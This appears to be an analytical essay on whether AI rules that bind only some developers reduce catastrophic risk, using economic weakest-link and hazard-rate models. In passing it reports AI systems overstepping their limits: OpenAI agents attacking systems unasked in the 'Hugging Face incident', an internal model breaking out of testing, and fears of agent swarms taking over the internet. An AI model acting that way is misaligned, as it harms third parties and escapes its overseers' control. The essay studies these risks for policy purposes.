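# Weakest-link risk in AI and the value of regulating only some developers

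## The weakest-link objection and the rules it is aimed at

A weakest-link risk is a danger whose size depends on the least careful of the parties able to cause it. Disease eradication works this way, because an infection can spread again from the last country that failed to vaccinate. In AI policy, the parties are the companies and laboratories that train the most capable models, and the danger is a catastrophe, such as someone designing a pathogen with a model's help or an AI system acting against its developer's wishes with nobody able to stop it. Several governments now regulate some of these developers, but no rule binds all of them. The weakest-link objection is that a rule that misses the least careful developer protects nobody from that developer.

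The *frontier* means the most capable AI models at a given time, released or not. In late 2026 three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, lead the frontier, and other developers are some months behind. The leaders keep their models' parameters, the numbers set during training, on servers they control, and sell access to the models. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the parameters, so anyone can download the model, run it and alter it, for example by training away its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese firms such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. A *covered developer* is one that a given rule applies to, and an *uncovered developer* is one that it does not apply to. A *partial regime* is a law or agreement that covers only some of the developers able to cause serious harm.

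The objection to partial regimes then runs as follows.

1. Several developers can build models capable of causing a catastrophe, or soon will.
2. One careless developer among them is enough to bring a catastrophe about.
3. The existing rules bind only some of these developers.
4. A catastrophe therefore remains possible, however well the covered developers behave.
5. The rules therefore achieve little.

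The rules leave some developers out, and few people doubt that several developers will reach dangerous capabilities, though it matters a good deal when each of them does. The claim that one careless developer is enough could mean that any single developer could cause a catastrophe, which is plausible. It could also mean that the least careful developer alone determines how much risk there is. That is a far stronger claim, and the objection's conclusion requires something close to it.

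There is more reason to doubt the step from "still possible" to "achieves little". Regulating only some developers may make a catastrophe less likely or delay it, even if it remains possible. The value of either effect depends on whether the danger arises all at once, when somebody passes a certain level of capability, or builds up with every model and every month of use. It also depends on how long uncovered developers need to catch up, what defenders can do in the meantime, and how uncovered developers react, since they may speed up when the others slow down or may adopt the same practices.

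A stronger version of the objection is that partial rules do harm, because careful developers lose ground to careless ones. Both versions played a part in a decision that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, made in February 2026.

### Anthropic's change of policy

In September 2023, Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy that required stricter safeguards once a model reached a set level of capability, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research center on AI governance. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026.

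Anthropic gave its reason in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It argued that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on many developers, so a promise that considers only Anthropic's own models misses what matters to society. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. This is the harsher version of the objection. It holds only if rivals would continue regardless and useful safety research requires a position near the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but it thought it likely and was preparing for it.

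An appendix lists the conditions under which Anthropic would still delay. They concern "highly capable" models, roughly those able to compress two years of AI progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. It promises no delay if a careless rival is close behind, so it fully accepts the weakest-link objection where rules cover only some developers.

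Anthropic kept other duties because they do not depend on competitors. It still promises safeguards to keep its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons, a public Risk Report every three to six months, and a published list of safety goals, which it describes as targets rather than hard commitments. It had revised the policy three more times by May 26, 2026, according to its version list.

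Competition was only part of the explanation. In the post that announced the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first, that nobody could tell when a model had crossed a threshold, would be a problem even for a developer with no rivals. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were out before they ended. The second reason was a political climate hostile to regulation. The third was that some safeguards were beyond the reach of any single company. For example, the think tank RAND judged the highest of its security standards for model parameters "currently not possible" and thought that meeting it would probably require help from the national security community. According to Semafor,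 an executive who spoke to TIME gave competition as the main reason, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The same post contains evidence against the objection. Anthropic reports that it introduced its stricter safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of its own. The spread of these policies counts against the view that regulating only some developers achieves nothing.

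Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI companies closely, writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the newspaper account, in which the company diluted its commitments under competitive pressure, is too simple but not wrong. He reports that many well-informed outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some of them no longer trust any laboratory's safety promises. "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" he asks. Anthropic cites its rivals' freedom as the reason for not binding itself, and each rival can now cite Anthropic. The reasoning is circular, because some developers will stay unbound partly as a result of accepting the argument against binding themselves.

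A pledge by a single company is also the narrowest form of partial coverage. The competitors who worried Anthropic most were other American companies at the frontier, and one statute can bind all of them. Anthropic thought it would be best for outside bodies to have authority over every relevant frontier developer, but the rules in force fall well short of that.

### Whom the existing rules cover

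California was the first American state to act. Its SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The main duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a breach. Developers above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold must still report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about new models. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments then brought its scope close to California's, with the same computing and revenue thresholds.

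Illinois added SB 315 in early 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, groups it with the California and New York laws as transparency laws, all of which his company supported. He argues that it is now time for binding rules like those for aviation, including mandatory technical testing. The California and New York laws require nothing of that kind. Covered companies must meet documentation, publication and reporting requirements, but they don't need permission to train or release a model.

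Lawmakers chose revenue as a test to spare small firms, although the legal site Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions free them from the burden. Revenue, however, is a poor guide to danger. Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, planning to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. A company that kept to such a plan would stay under the $500 million threshold however capable its models became. The computing-power test is also weak, because developers learn to build capable models with less computation. DeepSeek trained V3, its best-known model of 2024, with roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, far below California's threshold. A Chinese laboratory may exceed both thresholds, but California can do little to enforce its law if the laboratory has no staff or assets there.

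The European Union's AI Act covers more models than the Californian law. It treats a general-purpose model (one that can perform many different tasks) as carrying "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure, and the European Commission can add models below that threshold based on their capabilities. Providers of such models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The Act applies to any provider that places a model on the European market, wherever the provider is based, and publishing the weights does not remove these duties. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot therefore fall under it if they offer a model above the threshold in Europe. Meta refused in 2025 to sign the Commission's code of practice, which is one way to show compliance, but the Act still binds Meta. The rule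 does not cover developers who stay off the European market, or smaller models, including any that reach dangerous capabilities with little compute, unless the Commission adds them.

The US government has relied more on agreement than on law. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, under a framework that the government keeps confidential. In September, a group of advocates asked President Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The review reportedly exempts open-weight models from American developers, so it would not cover firms such as the chipmaker Nvidia, which publishes open models. Chinese developers do not take part in the review.

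It is unclear how voluntary the arrangement is. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration restricted frontier releases that same summer, with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials judged its capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's models. The restrictions were based on capability, and in practice they applied to the two leading companies.

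The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29, 2026. It commits the six large American AI companies that signed it to internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast the signatories may advance, so its effect on racing between them is open to dispute. The vice president presented it as proof that the administration would rather work with the companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord doesn't cover developers that did not sign it, including all the Chinese laboratories.

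| Rule | Force | Cut-off | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | Law | More than 10^26 training operations; main duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Start-ups with little revenue; in practice, most Chinese laboratories |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Law | More than 10^25 training operations, or a decision by the Commission | Smaller models; developers who stay off the European market |
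| US pre-release review | Voluntary | Unpublished | Chinese developers; reportedly, American open-weight models |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Signature | Everyone except six American companies |

The same few American companies appear in every row. Developers who publish their weights from abroad mostly do not. The European Act is the only rule that formally covers them, and it depends on their wanting to do business in Europe. Step 3 of the objection is therefore sound. The rules also do not slow any developer down, and a series of proposals in the second half of 2026 responded to this second gap.

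### Proposals to pace the frontier

The phrase comes from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July. They warn that automating AI research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control, and that every company and every country is under heavy pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to back an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they do not ask for a slowdown itself.

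In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that two developments had changed his mind. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the building of its successors. And in what became known as the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, but he now thought that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger.

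His plan has three steps, each covering more developers. First, every frontier company should give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic immediately committed to this and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries should agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Third, the United States and other democracies should seek an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as compliance can be verified.

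Taking in evaluators, the only step that Anthropic takes alone, slows nothing by itself. The company's February position therefore stands, and it promises no delay while a careless rival is close behind. Of the two delays it did promise in February, one applies when Anthropic is clearly in the lead, and the other requires proof that every close competitor is careful too. If rivals also took in evaluators, the evaluators could supply that proof. Competition law is another obstacle, since rivals who agree to hold back a product may look like a cartel. Lawfare quotes a market-leading developer that expects it would slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same, and its contributor argues that uncertainty over antitrust law discourages cooperation on safety.

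The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, responded favorably to Amodei's essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing makes the risks worse but objected to Amodei making the case, because his company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares to the public. Karpf also doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself. His objection applies to voluntary pacing, but not to pacing that a legislature imposes.

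On September 28, more than 20 researchers published a paper through a University of Cambridge program on AI and policy, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026). They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity. The researchers warned that AI able to automate AI research might compress years of progress into months or less, and urged governments to prepare before that begins. Two weeks later, about 400 researchers called for an international body to enforce safety standards, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards for AI systems* (Reuters, 2026). Of all these requests, theirs comes closest to full coverage.

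In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned his plan into principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the whole frontier. By then, evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. Amodei still rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build the technology first. He wants Washington to keep its export controls on China while seeking cooperation on safety. For now, even the most ambitious plan from inside the industry would slow developers in democratic countries and rely on diplomacy for those in China.

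## How the risks from several developers combine

How much a plan like Amodei's would reduce the total danger depends on how the risks from separate developers combine. Economists studied the same question long before AI companies existed, because many of a community's protections depend on many people who each decide alone how much to do.

### Sums, minimums and maximums

A public good, such as a stable climate or the eradication of a disease, benefits everyone, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. Economists traditionally treated the amount of a public good as the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules that matter in practice. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under the best-shot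 rule, it gets as much as its largest contributor provides, as when many people pursue the same prize for the community and one success is enough.

Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest-link rule with an imaginary low-lying island, Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a dike along his own stretch of coast. A rising sea comes in over the lowest dike and floods the whole island, however high the others are. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the three rules to computer systems, whose reliability depends on the work of many programmers and administrators. He compared such a system to a walled city, whose defense may depend on the strength of a wall that all the builders work on (the sum), the height of that wall at its lowest point (the minimum), or the height of the tallest of several walls (the maximum).

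Varian then asked how much effort people would choose to make. In his model, people differ in how much they gain if the system works and in how much each unit of effort costs them. Under the sum rule, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, everyone else free rides, and the group does too little. Under the minimum rule, the person with the lowest ratio determines how reliable the system is. The others match that person's effort, because anything more is wasted.

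Nobody gains by free riding under the weakest-link rule, since a person who contributes nothing gets nothing. Hirshleifer accordingly found that the shortfall in public goods is milder under this rule than under the sum rule, and worse under the best-shot rule. But people need confidence in one another to contribute. In a simple textbook version of the game, which Brooks reproduces in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, two players can each pay 1 to contribute, and each receives 2 only if both do. A contributor therefore gains 1 if the other player contributes and loses 1 otherwise. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 resembles a strategy for this game, because the company does not promise to delay if a close rival is careless.

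The two rules also call for different kinds of regulation. Under the sum rule, the best outcome in Varian's model is for the person with the lowest costs to do all the work, so he would make that person alone pay for a failure. Regulating only one party can then be ideal. Under the minimum rule, one party's effort adds nothing unless the others match it. Varian therefore recommends a standard of care for everybody, with liability for whoever falls short of it.

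Brooks doubts that the island is a good example of the strict minimum rule. An islander who is worried about flooding can build a dike around all of his land, including the inland border. If two people each own half of a square island, the worried one must then build a dike as long as three sides of the island instead of two. He pays more, but he stays dry whatever his neighbor does. The strict minimum rule holds only where people cannot protect themselves separately. In AI, whether they can depends on the danger. A hospital can repair its own software against hackers who use a careless developer's model, but nobody can separately protect themselves against an AI system that has escaped human control everywhere.

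### The categories applied to AI

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues at Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and other institutions, sorts the parts of AI safety into Hirshleifer's three types. It treats common standards for safety assessment as a sum, which needs broad participation because developers may otherwise move to places with laxer rules. Basic safety capabilities and monitoring are a weakest link, so every jurisdiction where anyone develops or deploys AI should have them. Breakthroughs are a best shot, since one team might find, for example, a better way of proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, and everyone could then use it. The paper recommends matching the remedy to the type, so that governments don't waste time negotiating treaties over things single firms can do, or firms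 waste time on things only a treaty can achieve.

The paper classifies safety measures but doesn't provide a way to calculate the combined risk from several developers, and it relies on the weakest-link category more than its argument justifies. Its reason for using that category is that "unsafe AI development in any location could generate risks for all". That is very likely true, but it doesn't follow that care elsewhere achieves nothing. The paper also observes that most of the risk may originate in a handful of countries, in which case regulating only some developers could address much of it.

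A 2016 article published by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, used a longer list by the economist Scott Barrett. Barrett's list separates weakest-link goods, such as disease eradication, from "mutual restraint", which covers goods that exist because countries refrain from doing something, such as spreading nuclear weapons. The article classed the technical problem of making a superintelligent system safe as one that depends on the single best effort, and treated restraint among governments as the harder part. Barrett's distinction is useful because restraint can partly fail, whereas a disease is either eradicated or not. Four nuclear-armed states are outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and each adds to the danger of nuclear war, but the danger would presumably be greater with twenty such states.

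### Shared risk

A *shared risk* is one that any single developer can cause and that everyone suffers, so that each developer's chance of causing it adds to the total. Suppose that over some period developer 1 has a probability p₁ of causing a catastrophe, developer 2 a probability p₂, and so on. Suppose also that the failures are independent, meaning that a failure at one developer makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. The world avoids a catastrophe only if every developer avoids one, so the probabilities multiply:

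chance of no catastrophe = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the total risk is 41%. If a rule cuts the risk from three of the developers to 2% each, the total falls to 24%, even though the risk from the other two is unchanged.

Under the strict minimum rule, the total risk is that of the least careful developer, which is 10% both before and after regulation. The strict minimum therefore makes regulation look less effective than the product formula does, but it also makes the total risk look smaller, at 10% instead of 41%. It ignores the number of developers, so it can't account for the worry that too many companies are building dangerous AI. With ten developers at 10% each, the product formula gives a total risk of 65%, while the strict minimum is still 10%.

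The product formula also gives the value of a partial regime directly. The covered developers have some joint chance of causing no catastrophe, and so do the uncovered ones. The gain from the rule is

gain = (uncovered developers' chance of no catastrophe) × (rise in covered developers' chance of no catastrophe)

In the example, the two uncovered developers have an 81% chance of both avoiding a catastrophe. The rule raises that chance for the other three from 73% to 94%, so the chance that all five avoid one rises by 17 percentage points (0.81 × 0.21). The gain shrinks if the uncovered developers are riskier. If one of them has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe instead of 10%, the chance that both avoid one falls from 81% to 9%, and the rule lowers the total risk only from 93.4% to 91.5%. The gain is zero only if some uncovered developer is certain to cause a catastrophe.

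Raising the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by two percentage points is a small gain for a law. A rule that cut the worst developer's risk from 90% to 50% would raise that chance from about 7% to 33%, even if the other developers' risks stayed the same. The weakest-link objection is therefore right about priorities when one uncovered developer is far worse than the others, but wrong that nothing else helps. In both versions of the example, regulating the three covered developers makes avoiding a catastrophe 29% more likely, because the uncovered developers' chances of avoiding one multiply the overall chance by the same factor before and after regulation.

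When every developer's risk is small, the total is close to a plain sum. Five developers with a 1% risk each give a total of 4.9%. Shared risk is therefore nearer to Hirshleifer's sum rule than to his minimum rule, but Varian's conclusion about free riders doesn't carry over. His free riders stay idle because extra effort is worth less once somebody else has supplied plenty. Under the product formula, leaving aside the commercial reward for getting ahead, each developer has more reason to be careful when the others are careful too, because a catastrophe from elsewhere is then less likely to make its care pointless.

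The formula treats the uncovered developers' risk as fixed, although they may react to a rule by speeding up or by adopting its requirements themselves. It also covers a single period and leaves out when in that period the danger arises.

The strict minimum rule is close to true for deliberate misuse. A person who wants help making a pathogen or breaking into a bank can try several models and use whichever one complies. If one sufficiently capable model has no working safeguards, refusals by all the others offer little protection against that person. Open-weight models make this easier because users can often remove their safeguards without much trouble, as Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. When an AI system escapes its own developer's control, nobody has chosen where that happens, so every developer who prevents it removes one of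 the places where it could. The weakest-link objection is therefore much stronger for misuse than for loss of control, and even for misuse it requires the unguarded model to be about as capable as the guarded ones.

### Failures with a common cause

The assumption that developers' risks are independent is doubtful. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that nobody, including the big companies, currently knows how to align AI, or make it reliably pursue what people intend, so there is no solution for hobbyists with open models to spoil. Developers also train their models in broadly similar ways, so methods that fail at one company may well fail at the others.

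In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that the usual methods do not work, in which case every developer causes a catastrophe, and otherwise nobody does. Each developer still has a 10% chance of failing, as before, but the total risk is 10% instead of 41%. A rule that makes three of the five much safer does not reduce the total risk, because the other two still fail whenever the methods do.

A milder version is more realistic. Suppose there is a 20% chance that alignment is hard. If it is, each developer has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. If it is easy, none of them causes one. Each developer's risk is again 10%. The total risk is about 19%, and cutting three developers' risk to 2% each lowers it to 16%. The rule therefore reduces the total risk by three percentage points, compared with 17 when the developers' risks were fully independent.

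The possibility that failures share a cause supports the objection better than the image of a chain does. If they do, neither adding a developer nor making some developers safer changes the total risk much. But regulation can make more difference if it also affects the shared cause. Suppose that safety research at the covered developers halves the chance that alignment stays hard, from 20% to 10%, and that everybody adopts the results. The total risk falls from 19% to about 10%, even if the covered developers become no more careful in other respects. Such research is a best-shot good, meaning that its benefit depends on the most successful effort, and it can also make unregulated developers safer.

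Safety research can reduce the risk from developers the regulation doesn't cover only if the results reach them. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which work that makes AI safer often makes it more capable too. Companies and governments then have a reason to keep that work from their rivals. Uncovered developers must also want to use the results, which is more likely when the results improve their products.

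Regulation can even create a common cause of failure. If all covered developers rely on the same few evaluators and the same tests, they will all miss any danger that those tests miss.

### Leaders or followers

In the five-developer example, every company started out equally dangerous. In practice, the risk may be very unequal, and the value of regulating only the leaders depends heavily on their share of it. The leaders' share is higher because they have the strongest models, some of them unreleased, and lower because the followers have weaker safeguards.

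The most detailed evidence on a leading developer comes from METR, an independent organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic gave it internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which does the same.) Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own work on the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. METR found no bottleneck that would keep the speed-up from going further. In Mowshowitz's view, the data on internal models rule out the possibility that progress made one jump and otherwise kept its old pace, which someone could still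 argue from the released models alone.

Faster progress does not necessarily mean a high chance of catastrophe. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra (2026) went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment, and she concluded from the published version that Anthropic had passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". That threshold requires overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI's contribution. Cotra notes that Anthropic had stated in a securities filing earlier that week that it "may imminently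 meet" the threshold.

Outsiders can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, reasoning that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a sensible precaution, but the public must then rely on METR's judgment about the leading developer.

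*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that more than two dozen sources believed the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. This is testimony from the companies that employ the most people to look for such problems. A less careful developer might have the same problems and not notice them.

The Hugging Face incident, named after a platform where developers share AI models, was also a real failure. METR investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. According to Anton Leicht's essay *Locked Down*, the model behind the attack was an internal one that broke out of testing. A government review just before release comes too late for that kind of failure. It would take rules on how developers test and use models internally, and those rules could reach the leading companies most easily.

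In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, posted on the forum LessWrong on November 24, danielms (2026) argues that the biggest present danger is recursive self-improvement and that open-weight models are nowhere near it. In danielms's view, these models are not intelligent enough and cannot work alone for long enough, and smaller laboratories could not use them for this purpose because AI research takes enormous computing power. The leaders' internal models are far ahead, and the gap is probably widening. For this reason, danielms wants governments to stop frontier development and thinks that doing so does not require a ban on open-weight models. The post discloses at the top that danielms works for a company that serves open-weight models.

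The point about computing power is strong because it would hold even for a follower with no scruples. The claim that the gap is widening has less support. danielms cites METR's assessment, which compares Anthropic's present pace with its own past pace and doesn't measure how fast the followers are moving. Hedlin thinks the gap between open-weight models and the best closed American ones is narrowing, while *Open Questions On Open Weights* says it has stayed at about six months for several years. They may not all be measuring the same gap, since danielms counts models that the public has never seen.

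Others accept that the leaders are the main danger now but expect this to change. Leicht calls it a "transient artefact", arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI look like the most dangerous places because they alone have models above a certain level of danger. He expects much worse than the Hugging Face attack once less careful developers and people with bad intentions have such models. He adds that the safeguards Washington relied on when it allowed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 will never work for open models. Other developers may soon catch up in hacking skills. Hedlin cites a July estimate by the British government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind.

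Hacking offers early evidence of what happens when followers catch up. In April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills, some commentators warned of disaster if criminals ever got hold of it. By the fall, GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had similar abilities. More than a month after its release, Lambert (2026) had written in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that little seemed to have changed, and that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked. Then a wave of critical security flaws, called "Black October", was found in widely used software. Researchers at Epoch AI also used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computers of Firefox users who visited it. Lambert still largely stands by his view, but nervously. He notes that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and he now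 expects an expensive period of repairs. So far, the harm from followers' models looks expensive rather than catastrophic. That is weak reassurance about biology, where vulnerabilities can't be patched overnight.

The next table illustrates the disagreement with invented percentages, assuming that failures are independent. In each row, a rule covers three leading developers and cuts the risk from each to a fifth of its original level, while the risk from each of two followers stays the same.

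| Risk from each leader | Risk from each follower | Shared risk, before and after | Strict minimum rule, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% → 24% | 10% → 10% |
| 20% | 2% | 51% → 15% | 20% → 4% |
| 2% | 20% | 40% → 37% | 20% → 20% |

If the leaders create most of the risk, as danielms believes, a rule for them alone removes most of it. If the followers do, as Leicht expects they eventually will, the same rule cuts the total by three percentage points. In the second row, regulating only the leaders cuts the total from 20% to 4% even under the strict minimum rule, because the leaders are the weakest link, which undermines the objection on its own terms. A developer can take more precautions than anyone else and still be the most likely to cause a catastrophe if its models are far enough ahead of its ability to control them.

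## Risks with a threshold and risks that build up over time

The product formula for shared risk treats a period as a whole. To see when in the period the danger arises, researchers use the *hazard rate*, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rates of all the months gives a total, H, and

chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

where e is a constant, about 2.718. A hazard rate of 0.01 a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a chance of about 11%. The chance is a little lower than H because a catastrophe can strike in a later month only if the world came safely through the earlier ones. The gap widens as H grows, so an H of 1.39 means a 75% chance.

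If developers fail independently, their hazard rates add. This is equivalent to the product formula, because multiplying two developers' chances of avoiding a catastrophe, e^(−H₁) × e^(−H₂), gives e^(−(H₁ + H₂)).

A *cumulative risk* builds up with time, the number of models and the amount of use, so removing any part of it lowers the total. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a risk of this kind, in which the hazard rate of human extinction rises gradually as AI makes the economy grow. A *threshold risk* stays close to zero until some developer passes a certain level of capability, and whether the harm occurs is then largely decided at once. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) gives a simple version, in which the loss is zero below a critical level and jumps once that level is passed.

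### State risks and transition risks

The value of delay also depends on whether the danger comes from having a capability or from acquiring it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called these state risk and step risk in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The philosopher Toby Ord calls a step risk a *transition risk*, which is now the more common name. The EA Forum's reference entry *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids to explain state risk. An asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because the exposure lasts a year longer. A transition risk arises only in the move to a new state, and its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes. The entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a transition risk.

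In an interview with Ord, Andy Fitch concluded that people should deal with state risks as fast as possible and manage transition risks as sustainably as possible.

State and transition risk do not correspond neatly to cumulative and threshold risk. If each new model poses a small danger when its developer first trains it, that danger is a transition risk, but it still builds up with each model. Crossing a threshold can also create a lasting state risk, as the invention of nuclear weapons did.

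Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, worked out what the distinction means for the pace of technology. In their model of state risk, the hazard rate depends on how advanced technology is. The world passes through each level once, so the total danger, H, is the sum over all levels of the hazard rate multiplied by the time spent there. Faster progress shortens that time. If technology stopped for good at a level with any danger, H would grow without limit and a catastrophe would eventually be certain. They illustrate this by imagining a return to 1924. The hazard rate then was perhaps much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

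Their results for transition risk are less clear-cut. If running two risky experiments at the same time is exactly as dangerous as running them one after the other, speed makes no difference. If running them together is more dangerous, slower is safer, and if it is less dangerous, faster is safer. A complete stop is safest, since nobody takes the later steps. A partial regime cannot achieve a complete stop, because the uncovered developers still take those steps.

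The two economists warn against reading their paper as a case against regulating risky technologies. Their result on state risk applies when all technology accelerates at once. If protective measures improve independently, speeding up everything else can lower the chance of long-term survival, in one of their examples to zero. Rules for AI developers slow one technology while vaccines and software repairs continue to improve, so this exception fits such rules better than the main result does.

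### The same partial regime in two cases

In the cumulative case, a rule that covers only the leading developers can still roughly halve the total risk. Suppose the leaders together contribute 0.03 per month to the hazard rate and the uncovered developers contribute 0.01. Over 24 months, H is 0.96 and the risk is 62%. If the rule makes the leaders careful enough to cut their contribution to 0.006, H falls to 0.38 and the risk to 32%. The uncovered developers still contribute 0.01 per month, which would produce a risk of 21% on its own, so no rule for the leaders can reduce the total below that.

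In the threshold case, the leaders would cross a dangerous level at month 12 without the rule, with a 50% chance of catastrophe. The uncovered developers cross it at month 18 with or without the rule. If only the first crossing can cause the catastrophe, a rule that keeps the leaders below the level delays the danger by six months. If preparation halves the danger every year, that delay cuts the risk from 50% to 35%. If preparation doesn't improve, the delay doesn't reduce the risk, and the weakest-link objection is correct even though the leaders obeyed the rule perfectly.

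The delay can also do harm. Suppose the uncovered developers are so much less careful that the risk would have been 71% if they had crossed at month 12. Six months of preparation would bring that back to 50%, so the rule would gain nothing. If they are even less careful, it would have been better to let the leaders cross first. This is why Anthropic no longer promises to pause while a careless rival is close behind.

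A rule can regulate how developers cross the threshold instead of when. If the leaders still cross at month 12, but with precautions that lower the danger from 50% to 20%, the risk is 20%, which is better than the 35% that delay achieves. If only the first crossing matters, a rule that binds only the leaders covers the right developers. Relying on this would be optimistic, since one safe crossing may not protect anyone from the next developer. If each crossing carries its own danger, the uncovered developers add a separate 35% risk, but the same precautions still lower the total from 68% to 48%.

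### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Both versions of the threshold case assume that the dangerous level is known, but nobody knows where it lies or whether there is only one.

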